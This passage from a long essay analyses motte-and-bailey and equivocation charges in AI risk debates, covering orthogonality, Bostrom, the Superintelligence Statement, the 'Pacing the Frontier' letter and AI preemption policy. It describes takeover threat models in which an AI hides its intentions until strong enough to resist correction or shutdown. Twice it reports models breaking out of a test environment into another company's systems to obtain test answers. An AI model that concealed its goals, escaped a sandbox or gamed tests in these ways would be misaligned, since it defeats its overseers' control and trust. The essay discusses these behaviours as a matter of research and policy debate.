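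The second premise is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed. An AI that wants to make paperclips can't make them if someone switches it off, and it can make more with more money and materials. An AI that wants to count sand would also have reason to stay on and acquire resources. The thesis would explain how a machine could harm people without hating them, but not which final goal it would have.

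In a comment under the post, Cooper doubted, more tentatively than in the post itself, that intelligence leads to a drive to acquire resources. Cooper noted that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, uses whatever computing power its operators provide and never seeks more. Some intelligent people, such as Jeff Bezos, acquire a great deal, but others, such as the physicist Edward Witten, devote themselves to their subject and acquire very little. A reader replied that AlphaZero is not intelligent enough to be a test, and that people are products of evolution and mostly well disposed towards one another. The reply is fair, because a program that can only represent a board game cannot plan to buy computers, but this also means that AlphaZero supports neither side. Engineers might also avoid the problem by building AI as a collection of limited services, as the researcher Eric Drexler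 has proposed, instead of one system that pursues a goal without limit. Defenders of the second premise answer that training might produce such a system even if nobody set out to build one.

The argument depends most on its third premise. Cooper doubted it mainly because almost all developers want AI that is compatible with human life. If friendly goals are about as easy to produce as any others, developers will mostly produce them. Another critic, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, argued that engineers could in principle build cars to pursue any goal, but that this is almost no evidence about the cars they will build.

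The worried side's best answers to this don't mention orthogonality. Developers can want the right thing and ask for the wrong one, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A measure that tracks what we want can stop tracking it once a system works hard to maximise the measure (Goodhart's law). And a system that behaves well in training may have acquired a goal other than the intended one that produces the same behaviour there ("inner misalignment"). These are claims about how training works, so researchers can test them by experiment. One of Cooper's readers added that clever people had worked on the problem for years without finding a general solution, which is some evidence that it is hard.

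The fourth premise is about time and concealment. People could examine a faulty system, retrain it or switch it off. The usual reply is that a capable AI with the wrong goal would anticipate this and behave well until it was strong enough to resist, and that developers would have to get everything right on the first attempt. Critics answer that developers can make many small corrections before then. One critic compared this to animal breeding, arguing that if thoughtful, friendly people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, the descendants would quite likely have both traits, at least within the present range of human ability. The same critic thought the method might fail far beyond that range, where superintelligence would be. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether corrections that work on weaker systems would also work on much stronger ones.

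### Whether anyone rests the case on orthogonality

Steven Byrnes replied to Cooper that the thesis is "one little ingredient" of the case for taking AI safety seriously. He named Stuart Russell, Toby Ord and Bostrom himself among the well-known writers who give other reasons, and said he could not recall meeting anyone who treated orthogonality as the whole case. He also objected that neither poll mentioned that people will be trying to build friendly AI. He accepted something like the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated across all possible intelligent programs, but thought it much less likely that human programmers would produce an AI with a randomly chosen goal.

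Cooper answered that the post was about the much larger number of people who decide where to give money, which careers to recommend and which problems to study, not about experts. This narrows the charge considerably. Byrnes's list is good evidence of what the leading writers argue, but not of what their readers remember. Byrnes doubted the claim about readers too, because he didn't know where they would have picked up the idea.

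A critic in the same discussion thought he had found an expert doing it. Yudkowsky had once set out the case for the economist Bryan Caplan in four steps:

1. Intelligence can serve any compact goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI doesn't need to hate you to hurt you, since it could use your atoms to make paperclips, and it would hide its intentions until it was nearly certain of winning.
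3. AIs might gain capability very quickly and end up far ahead of us.
4. Together these make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve, because AGI "by default does things we regard as harmful" and will have routes to great power.

The critic said that this argument fails because it shows only that AI will not necessarily share our goals. AI could still be easy to align, the critic said, and we will obviously try to align it because we don't want to die. Another reader then quoted Yudkowsky's next sentence, which begins "But there are further reasons why the above problem might be difficult to solve", and the critic admitted not having seen it.

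That sentence answers the charge that Yudkowsky rested everything on the first step. He separated the claim that there is a problem from the claim that it is hard, and said the second needed more argument. The phrase "by default" is less clear. The first three steps give the claim some support if the phrase means "unless somebody makes an effort to prevent it", but not if it means "as things will probably go", because developers will make an effort. One of Yudkowsky's defenders took the phrase to mean business as usual, without any concerted effort to address existential risk. Cooper called it murky, since business as usual might include building AI that pursues only limited goals.

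Caplan accepted a non-trivial chance of dangerously "un-nice" AI, but only because he expected many governments to create it on purpose. That expectation, rather than accidental misalignment, was the bridging premise that led him to something like Cooper's second claim.

### The passage in *Superintelligence*

The accusation against Bostrom himself is more serious because his book persuaded many people to change careers. *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (Belrose, 2024) introduced a video in which Belrose and Lance Bush, a philosopher and psychologist, criticised the book's reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion that followed, Belrose said that the most straightforward reading of chapters 7 and 8 was "a possibility-therefore-probability fallacy". She added that without the fallacy, there would be little need to mention such a weak thesis.

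In the passage a commenter picked as most relevant, Bostrom writes that, given the orthogonality thesis, we cannot "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share values such as benevolence or scientific curiosity. He defers the question of whether a deliberate effort could produce one that does. He adds that it is no less possible, and "technically a lot easier", to build one that values nothing except calculating the digits of pi. He concludes that, "absent a special effort", the first superintelligence may have a similarly arbitrary or crudely simple goal.

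The commenter found two separate points here, that the thesis removes a comforting assumption and that simple goals are more likely because they are easier to build in. Like Belrose, the commenter rejected the second point, but said it was not an inference from possibility to probability. The commenter still thought that Bostrom should have warned readers against that fallacy and that he was partly to blame if they committed it.

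The commenter's reading is better. Bostrom's conclusion depends on the word "easier", which he would not have needed if he thought possibility was enough. He also limits the conclusion with "may" and "absent a special effort". As Cooper noticed, anyone who says that simple goals are easier to build asserts a fairly strong relationship between intelligence and goals, so Bostrom was not claiming that the two are unrelated.

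Bostrom assumed that simple goals are easier to give an AI. That makes sense if a programmer has to write the goal by hand, but it is less plausible now that developers train AI on vast amounts of human writing. Belrose argued that some goals are much harder to instil than others because the relevant training data are harder to find. It isn't obvious what data would produce a system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi. If Belrose is right, Bostrom relied on a false premise, and a critic can say so without accusing him of shifting between claims.

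The orthogonality thesis is worth defending even if it is a truism, because some people deny it. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip-maker could not realise that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Two philosophers have published an argument based on a similar question.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

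Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduced the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accused it of equivocation, not of a motte-and-bailey move.

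In the first premise, they said, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Each premise is true in its own sense, but the argument is then invalid because the word changes meaning between them. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because a program can be brilliant at Go yet have no abilities outside the game and pose no threat to anyone.

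To become dangerous, a Go program would have to reason about the world outside the game and recognize, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon imagined a vastly improved Go program that could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They thought it arbitrary to allow the first thought and exclude the second.

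Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider whether killing people is bad, since a superintelligence can consider anything we can. But it need not accept every claim it considers, and greater intelligence can make a false claim harder to accept, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing people, other things being equal, isn't bad. To decide whether to change its goal, the program needs a standard for comparing goals. Its only standard is its present goal, and by that standard keeping the goal is nearly always better. Häggström allowed exceptions, such as a paperclip-maker that a stronger AI bribes with a mountain of paperclips to change its goal. He also left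 open whether an objective morality could change this conclusion.

Shackel's method of replacing a word with its definition can test whether the argument equivocates on "intelligence". Müller and Cannon quote a definition of intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". With that definition substituted, the first premise is that machines far better than us at achieving goals in many environments are a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. The second is that any level of this ability can go with any goal. Both premises make sense under this one definition, which also excludes a program that knows only Go. So the charge of equivocation fails, and the disagreement is over whether a machine with this wide ability would also revise its goals on ethical grounds. Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes do. That is some evidence that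 minds can, but people grow up with many conflicting goals, and a machine need not be built that way.

Häggström's answer to Lindenfors is less satisfactory. He said that if the AI switched to preserving ecosystems, that would show paperclips had never been its real final goal. Like "no *true* Scotsman", this reply protects the thesis from any counterexample. It also makes the thesis less useful as a warning, because it no longer gives us any reason to think that the machines people build will have final goals in this strict sense. They might have goals that drift, goals that people can change, or no settled goals.

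A sceptic might also try to settle the matter by defining intelligence so that nothing with a monstrous goal could count as intelligent. Arbital points out that this would not make a paperclip-maker any less powerful. It would be a persuasive definition, because it would offer the reassurance that goes with the word "intelligent" without reducing the danger.

Even once repaired, the argument from "could have any goals" and "out of our control" shows only that disaster is possible. Müller and Cannon ended by granting that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, and that existential risk from AI is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

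### Selection pressure and the 2026 exchange

The same confusion can mislead critics of the thesis. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on LessWrong on 30 April 2026, conceded that strange minds are possible. But it argued that among agents that have to survive, improve themselves and compete, those whose goals favour intelligence, keeping options open and understanding the world have a Darwinian advantage over those with narrow goals. It concluded that we should not expect a superintelligence to remain devoted to something as empty as paperclips.

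Critics replied that this does not contradict the strong form of the thesis. Yudkowsky claimed that someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build an efficient mind with any feasible goal, not that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition. One critic called the latter claim trivially false. Another noticed that the post disputed both the claim that a superintelligence "can" keep an arbitrary goal and the claim that it "should be expected" to, and asked which one the writer meant.

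The writer answered that the strong thesis is that intelligence and goals are orthogonal, and that the post disputed this. The word "orthogonal" had thus caused an opponent of the thesis the same trouble that Cooper had described four years earlier. Readers who take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" will think that evidence of a correlation refutes Yudkowsky, but such evidence counts only against the forecast.

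The post raises a serious objection to the forecast, because if competition shapes the goals of advanced AI, those goals will not be random. But that isn't necessarily reassuring. An AI that values its own growth and freedom of action for their own sake treats the second premise's instrumental goals as final goals, and it might want the same resources that people need.

### Verdicts

By the six tests for a fair charge, Bostrom did not commit a motte-and-bailey. A critic can quote his possibility claim, but in the *Superintelligence* passage he doesn't claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated, or that misalignment is almost certain. He gave a bridging premise, that simple goals are easy to build, and nobody in these exchanges has shown him falling back on mere possibility when challenged and then returning to a forecast. His wording was careless, though. He chose a name that many readers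 take to mean "uncorrelated", wrote that agents can "freely vary" along the two axes, and did not say plainly that the thesis implies nothing about what is likely.

Popular use of the thesis is more often at fault. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, calebp explained it by saying that "intelligence and motivation are not dependent on each other", and then that very intelligent agents with bad goals are possible. The first statement is Cooper's outer bailey and the second is the motte. The second is enough to support the point calebp was trying to make, that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so this too is careless wording.

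If the report is accurate, the people in Cooper's conversations did something worse. They answered someone who doubted that the risk was high with a thesis that is true whether the risk is high or low. That is the inference "motte, therefore bailey", and it is a bad argument. To call it a motte-and-bailey, a critic would need to quote a particular person who retreated to the possibility claim when questioned and later returned to the forecast. In another LessWrong discussion, a critic complained that people often reply "but orthogonality thesis!" to anyone who expects an AI to adopt interesting goals. A sympathetic reader suggested quoting one or two instances next time. Until somebody does, the charge against the wider community is plausible but unproven.

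Many of these people want donors to put AI ahead of pandemics or climate change, so it matters whether they hold the possibility claim or the forecast. Justifying that priority usually requires a substantial probability of disaster, which they have to argue for from how developers train AI and how well developers can correct it.

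## Public statements whose supporters want different things

People who sign the same public statement often agree on nothing except its text. One may want the ability to slow AI down, while another thinks we must slow it down to survive. A critic will be tempted to treat the first position as cover for the second, even though there may be no one among the many signatories who has made both claims.

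### What a signatory answers for

Shackel thought critics could hold the declared adherents of a doctrine jointly responsible, because some can promote the bailey while others defend the motte. The obvious objection is that this is guilt by association.

Which view is right depends on the group. Suppose a church's preachers tell their congregations that hell is real fire, while its theologians tell sceptics that hell is a metaphor. Both profess a creed meant to state what members believe, so an outsider can fairly ask which of the two the church teaches. Now suppose two people sign a petition against a motorway, one to protect newts and the other to protect the value of her house. The petition records only what they agree on, so we can't infer one signer's reasons from the other's.

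Most public statements about AI are petitions. A signatory is responsible for the words, what follows from them, and her own account of why she signed, but not for other people's reasons or newspaper headlines. She becomes responsible for more if she cites the other signatures to support her own stronger view, or if she says nothing when she learns that organisers are using her name for something she didn't sign. The organisers have more responsibility than signatories because they choose the wording and run the publicity.

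### Hedge drift

A claim can also grow stronger without any of its supporters changing their minds. Stefan Schubert, whom *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* quotes, called this "hedge drift". An author qualifies a claim, which makes it easier to defend but less striking. Other people then repeat it without the qualifications. If each retelling has a one in five chance of dropping a particular hedge, the hedge has about a one in three chance of surviving five retellings.

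Schubert suspected that some authors want others to spread the bailey for them while they "sit safe in the motte". Nobody can catch these authors switching between claims, because they never do. He also argued that authors with no such plan still have an obligation to prevent a bad result if they have strong reason to expect it and could prevent it by fairly simple means.

The July 2025 LessWrong post *Authors have a responsibility to communicate clearly* makes a related argument against excusing an author who "was right but was writing sloppily". It argues that an unclear claim does as much damage as a wrong one and that the excuse can cover for dishonesty. Schubert's standard is more demanding because it also applies to clear texts that other people are likely to garble.

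The weak point in his argument is the phrase "fairly simple means". If a scientist gives every paper a cautious title, journalists may write about a careless rival instead, which leaves the public worse informed. So the duty is strongest when one extra sentence would prevent the misunderstanding.

Drift also happens inside movements. In *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, Raymond Arnold gives the example of effective altruism. He believes its leaders mostly recommend a sane balance between helping others and living one's own life. But most people in a growing movement are new, and some of them post online that living on more than $20,000 a year is "basically murder". An outsider will hear more from the newcomers than from the leaders, and may conclude that the moderate version is a front.

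### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is conditional. As quoted in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), it assumes that superintelligence is built with present methods and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". A reader could accept the thesis and still oppose a ban, because they believe nobody will build superintelligence until the techniques and the understanding have improved.

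Yudkowsky and Soares therefore add further premises. They write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and that humanity now has nothing like the knowledge and skill needed to keep it aligned. Kraus thinks they have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds superintelligence. For instance, public alarm might lead to regulation, and weaker AI systems might help to make stronger ones safe. Kraus could raise these objections because Yudkowsky and Soares state their premises in the book.

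Yudkowsky and Soares state their policies openly. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, they want to stop anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight. They also want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, by airstrikes if necessary, even at the risk of nuclear war. Arnold's point about MIRI, that a group isn't hiding a radical policy it has stated publicly, applies here. A motte-and-bailey charge against Yudkowsky and Soares fails because they hold both the claim about AI's danger and the policy claim, argue from one to the other, and don't claim to have meant only the first.

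The reviewer also caused some hedge drift by writing that Yudkowsky and Soares want "all AI research" to stop immediately. The treaty proposal that Kraus quotes covers only research "that could result in superintelligence". A government might interpret "could" so broadly that the treaty covered nearly all AI research, but the reviewer doesn't mention the limit.

Reason also accuses the book of "linguistic sleight of hand" for defining intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. The reviewer argues that predicting and steering are separate, since an economist can understand a market without directing it, and that including steering in the definition assumes that intelligent machines will be dangerous. This is a charge of persuasive definition, and it fails when we replace the word "intelligence" with its definition. A machine that predicts and steers the world far better than we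 do sounds no safer than a "superintelligent" one. The definition does leave open whether anybody will build such a machine. The reviewer doubted it because language models "have no ability to act in the world", which is hard to maintain after July 2026. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* recounts that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that month and into another company's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

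In *More Was Possible*, Collier notes that the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, though they were much less certain of its main premise than its co-author Yudkowsky. She objects that the book's proposed chip limits can't be separated from the reasoning behind them. The limits make sense, she argues, if the danger will come from a single AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to monitor or for other systems to counter. Someone who expects slower progress and several competing systems should want different policies. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier didn't believe him. Alexander and Mowshowitz said which parts of the book they doubted, so critics can't hold them to those parts. Someone who praised the book only for "raising awareness" would have left unclear which of its claims they accepted.

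### The Superintelligence Statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Max Tegmark co-founded, published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed. The preamble lists concerns that range from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction", so people can sign without thinking extinction likely or being mainly worried about it.

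Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive. In the tweet that prompted Arnold to finish his post, Ball told a supporter that "you and I both know" the statement was a prelude to demanding that global institutions hold an "exclusive monopoly over the technology". He said it created a false appearance of consensus for a radical and dangerous policy.

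As a charge against the signatories, this fails the first test of fairness because it offers "you and I both know" instead of a quotation. The signatories also included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, who are unlikely to have shared a secret plan for world government.

Ball gave a better argument in a debate with Tegmark, which Shapira transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He said that researchers have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do so, and that group would have a monopoly. It might become "a global governmental cartel", which could be dangerous in itself. Ball is saying that this monopoly follows from the statement's text, whatever anyone secretly wants, and signatories are responsible for what follows from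 the text.

People disagree about whether it follows. The blogger Zvi collected the replies in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One critic pointed out that we ban unsafe technologies all the time without centralising power. Tegmark compared the statement to the demand to ban child labour, which people made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to put into practice. He also said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence for ever, because his worry was the condition for lifting the ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he had thought the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

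Requiring experts to agree that superintelligence is safe creates a problem for the signatories. If experts can't agree until somebody has built it, the ban is either permanent or needs an exception for approved research. One of Zvi's readers doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both of the ban's conditions. Signatories should be able to say how superintelligence could meet them, but they may prefer an answer other than Ball's, such as research on weaker systems.

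Opponents exaggerated the text as well. According to Zvi, who signed it, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called it a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi read the text as forbidding only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and said that people who think superintelligence is many years away should expect a ban to change very little for now. Ball answered that any legal definition would cover useful systems too. He imagined a future model that solves mathematics and outperforms every human lawyer and programmer without threatening anybody, and worried that a statute would ban it.

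Tegmark replied in the debate that the law needn't define superintelligence. Under his proposal, companies would have to show independent experts that their systems were safe, as drug makers must show the Food and Drug Administration. Ball observed that "instead of saying we should ban superintelligence", Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime.

This is the closest thing to a retreat in the exchange. Requiring a company to prove control before it gets a licence is a kind of conditional ban, so the two proposals overlap. But a panel of experts isn't a broad scientific consensus, and the public has no say in a drug approval. Tegmark first spoke about what companies could sell or release. He later said that nobody should be allowed to build superintelligence before it can be controlled, which is closer to the statement he was defending. The reason he gave for going further was that we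 are closer to knowing how to build it than how to control it. Because he gave that reason, the most he can fairly be accused of is careless wording.

Tegmark also used a statistic loosely, saying that 95 per cent of Americans in a new poll "don't actually want to race to superintelligence". Zvi reports that in the institute's polling, 64 per cent agreed with the statement and 5 per cent favoured the status quo. If this is the same poll, Tegmark's figure includes the 31 per cent of respondents who backed neither, and so had neither asked for a race nor opposed one.

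Arnold thought Ball's worry was reasonable. He asked people who seek agreement on simple statements to admit that such statements can grow into something larger, and to put some effort into preventing it. In return, he asked those who agree with a simple statement but fear where it will lead to cut the campaigners some slack, though "not infinite slack". He was less sure that the Future of Life Institute shared his standards than that MIRI did. The Future of Life Institute could act on his request by pointing out, if anyone cites the 71,000 signatures as support for a particular treaty, that the signatories never saw the treaty.

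### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the automation of AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development, but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

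Many readers will have heard that the letter simply called for a slowdown. The CNN report by Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, began by saying that staff had urged the government "to slow the pace" of AI development. MediaPost's *AI Developers Call For Slowdown, Could Stifle Ad Industry* (2026) repeated much of that sentence the next day. ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* said the signatories had "begged" the government to slow AI down. Those sentences left out the letter's qualifications, although CNN and ACS both quoted "may need the option to buy time" further down.

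The CNN report itself shows the loss. Anthropic welcomed agreement on the need for tools to pace AI, "including the ability to slow it". Gold paraphrased this as agreement on "the need to potentially slow AI development", although the full statement appears a few paragraphs later. Other journalists reported the same text accurately. The Next Web's headline was *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and The Decoder told readers that the letter "doesn't call for a stop or a pause".

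Some signatories do want a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an indefinite ban on AI development might soon become urgent. Danny Sawyer of Google, by contrast, called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves, before the government got involved. The headlines fit Gao's view but not Sawyer's. They also make the group sound larger than it is. A count quoted by Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* put the signatories at about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division, based on LinkedIn's staff figures.

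Ball signed too. By then he worked at OpenAI, and he wrote that he did not know "whether or when" a deliberate slowdown would be necessary but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. Someone could now tell him that they both know this letter is a prelude to a slowdown. He would rightly object that he had signed only what it says, as the signatories of the 2025 statement could have objected to him. (The two texts do differ. One demands a prohibition, and the other asks for the means to act later.)

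The request doesn't depend on the strong claim. Suppose a slowdown loses 20 units of value, but saves 50 if AI really is outrunning our ability to control it. Slowing down now makes sense only if the probability of that is above 40 per cent. But suppose preparing the tools uses up only 1 unit, and governments would use them only if the danger proved real. Using them would then gain 50 − 20 = 30 units, so preparation makes sense at any probability above 1/30, or about 3 per cent. Sawyer and Ball can therefore sign at a probability of 5 per cent, and Gao at 90 per cent.

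A critic can dispute the assumption that governments would use the tools only when necessary. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they impose a slowdown when the danger isn't real, the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of danger would be too low to justify preparation. A critic who argues this is responding to the letter's actual request, unlike one who attacks a demand to stop.

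The signatories did nothing wrong by the six tests. Gao states the strong claim under his own name, nobody has retreated from it to the letter's wording, and the letter's request doesn't depend on it. The letter's authors are slightly more open to criticism. Fortune (2026) found their language "notably careful and slightly vague". Soares complained that "address emerging risks" would make readers think of today's security failures while signatories had human extinction in mind, and he called "pace" a weasel word. Zvi, who admired the letter, agreed that "address emerging risks" was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", because plainer wording would have lost signatures. He wasn't speaking for the authors, so his remark isn't an admission on their part.

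They could have foreseen the headlines. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and Zvi says opponents have used that letter ever since to claim that anyone who worries about AI wants a pause. The sentence "We disagree about whether a slowdown is needed today" would have been true, and both Gao and Sawyer could have signed it. By Schubert's principle, they should have included it. Still, their own letter was clear enough for any journalist who read it to the end, and the headline writers deserve most of the blame.

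### One national standard for AI

Technology companies complain that every US state is writing its own AI laws, and say one national standard would be better. Their opponents suspect they want no binding rules at all. Congress could make federal law override state law (preemption), but it is unclear what it would put in place of the state laws.

Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. He answered critics at a public event by saying, "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said what matters is whether the country has a harmonised approach, and gave the example of state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they may keep to do it.

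That is a real difficulty, but uniformity says nothing about how strict the rules should be.

| Federal law | Satisfies someone who wants only uniform rules? | Satisfies someone who wants few rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules that replace state laws | yes | no |
| Light rules that replace state laws | yes | yes |
| A bar on state laws, with no federal rules | yes | yes |
| A strict minimum that states may exceed | no | no |

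Only the first row distinguishes the two people. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, came close to offering it to Schruers on the same panel when he said that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them in national law. If Schruers would accept that, he really does want what he says he wants. Opposing the last row doesn't show which aim a person has, because a national minimum that states may exceed would leave the patchwork in place. Some people also want a national framework without preemption. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes a bipartisan call for a framework that leaves states free to protect consumers, workers and children.

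Some of the campaign's proposals do need more than the case for uniformity. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. With no comprehensive federal law in place, the moratorium would have left large gaps, so its supporters needed to show that no rule was better than differing rules. CCIA took on a similar burden in May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law because the law risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". A veto would not have created a national standard. (He signed the law.)

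CCIA's figures have the same weakness. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which $561 billion was extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Adoption might speed up because companies would have one set of rules or because they would have fewer rules, but only the first reason would support the argument against a patchwork of state laws. His analysis also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law.

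The critics have evidence that the proposed rules are weak, but not of a plan to have no rules. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", which EPIC called "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But the White House openly stated its preference for light rules by calling the standard "minimally burdensome", and so did Schruers, who warned that day against "an overly restrictive approach". Some bills that override state laws would also impose requirements on companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that combined a freeze on state laws about AI development with audits of the leading developers every six months. A safety group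 told Roll Call that the draft did too little, which is an objection to the strength of its rules (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

The charge against Schruers is unproven. Nobody has quoted him saying that there should be no binding rules, or shown him returning to that position after retreating to uniformity. The veto request still counts against him on the sixth test, because it needed a premise that the argument from fragmentation doesn't supply. A critic could go further by asking him publicly whether he would support Butler's strict national law. A member company that has only endorsed "one national standard" has even less to answer for, unless it also lobbied for the moratorium.

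Defenders of state laws should face the same question. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the panel that states are "laboratories of democracy", which can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan proposed that her federal AI bill override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones alone. Under that rule a state could experiment with stricter requirements but not with looser ones. Anyone who defends the rule by praising state experiments needs a further reason for allowing only the stricter ones.

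## "AI as normal technology" and the claim that extinction talk distracts

Sceptics also use slogans, and two of the most popular are that AI is a "normal technology" and that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Each can mean either a modest claim that few people would dispute or a bold one that needs a lot of evidence.

### What "normal" means

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, set out their view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call electricity and the internet normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject a picture they find in both utopian and dystopian writing, of AI as a separate species that acts for itself and may become superintelligent.

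"AI as Normal Technology" says that its claim "AI is normal technology" is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Different evidence would count against each.

| Use | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | AI today is a tool, not a humanlike agent | systems that pursue aims their operators never gave them |
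| Prediction | AI will transform the economy over decades | rapid adoption in work where mistakes are costly |
| Prescription | we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies | dangers that ordinary regulation cannot deal with in time |

Someone can accept the description and doubt the prediction, because a tool may develop into something else. The prediction doesn't establish the prescription either. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that AI develops much as electricity did, and a 10 per cent chance of a superintelligence that nobody can control. The median outcome would then be normal, but the 10 per cent chance would justify precautions that nobody takes with electricity. Anyone who rejects those precautions has to argue that the danger is smaller than 10 per cent or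 that the precautions would do more harm than good, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue both.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use them. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had done little for productivity, because factories had to be redesigned around it. They expect similar delays with AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5–3.5 per cent of working hours.

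The blogger Scott Alexander disputed this in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at virtually every task within a couple of years. Alexander argued that the boldest users, not the most cautious institutions, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals are slow to buy software that predicts sepsis, but he cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in his scenario are the AI companies themselves, which can use AI for their own research without anyone's permission.

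These figures measure different things. A person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the total hours. If she advises a finance minister and asks what tariffs to set, the time she spends is a poor measure of the chatbot's effect. So adoption can be slow across the economy but fast in the few places that worry Alexander.

### A weak thesis and several strong ones

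In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. They restated their core thesis that a long chain of causes and effects separates an improvement in AI from its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This gives individuals, companies and governments many opportunities to shape the results. They said that many readers find this "almost tautological", and that they too regard it as "a very weak claim". They thought it worth stating because people who expect superintelligence have a different worldview, which seems just as obvious to them.

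The thesis that risks arise only at deployment isn't quite a tautology, because a developer can cause harm before releasing anything, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its models broke out of a test environment. Narayanan and Kapoor could count a test as a kind of deployment, but the thesis becomes less reassuring as "deployment" covers more activities.

They also make claims that nobody would call tautological:

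- AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.
- It will not do so at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.
- Superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.
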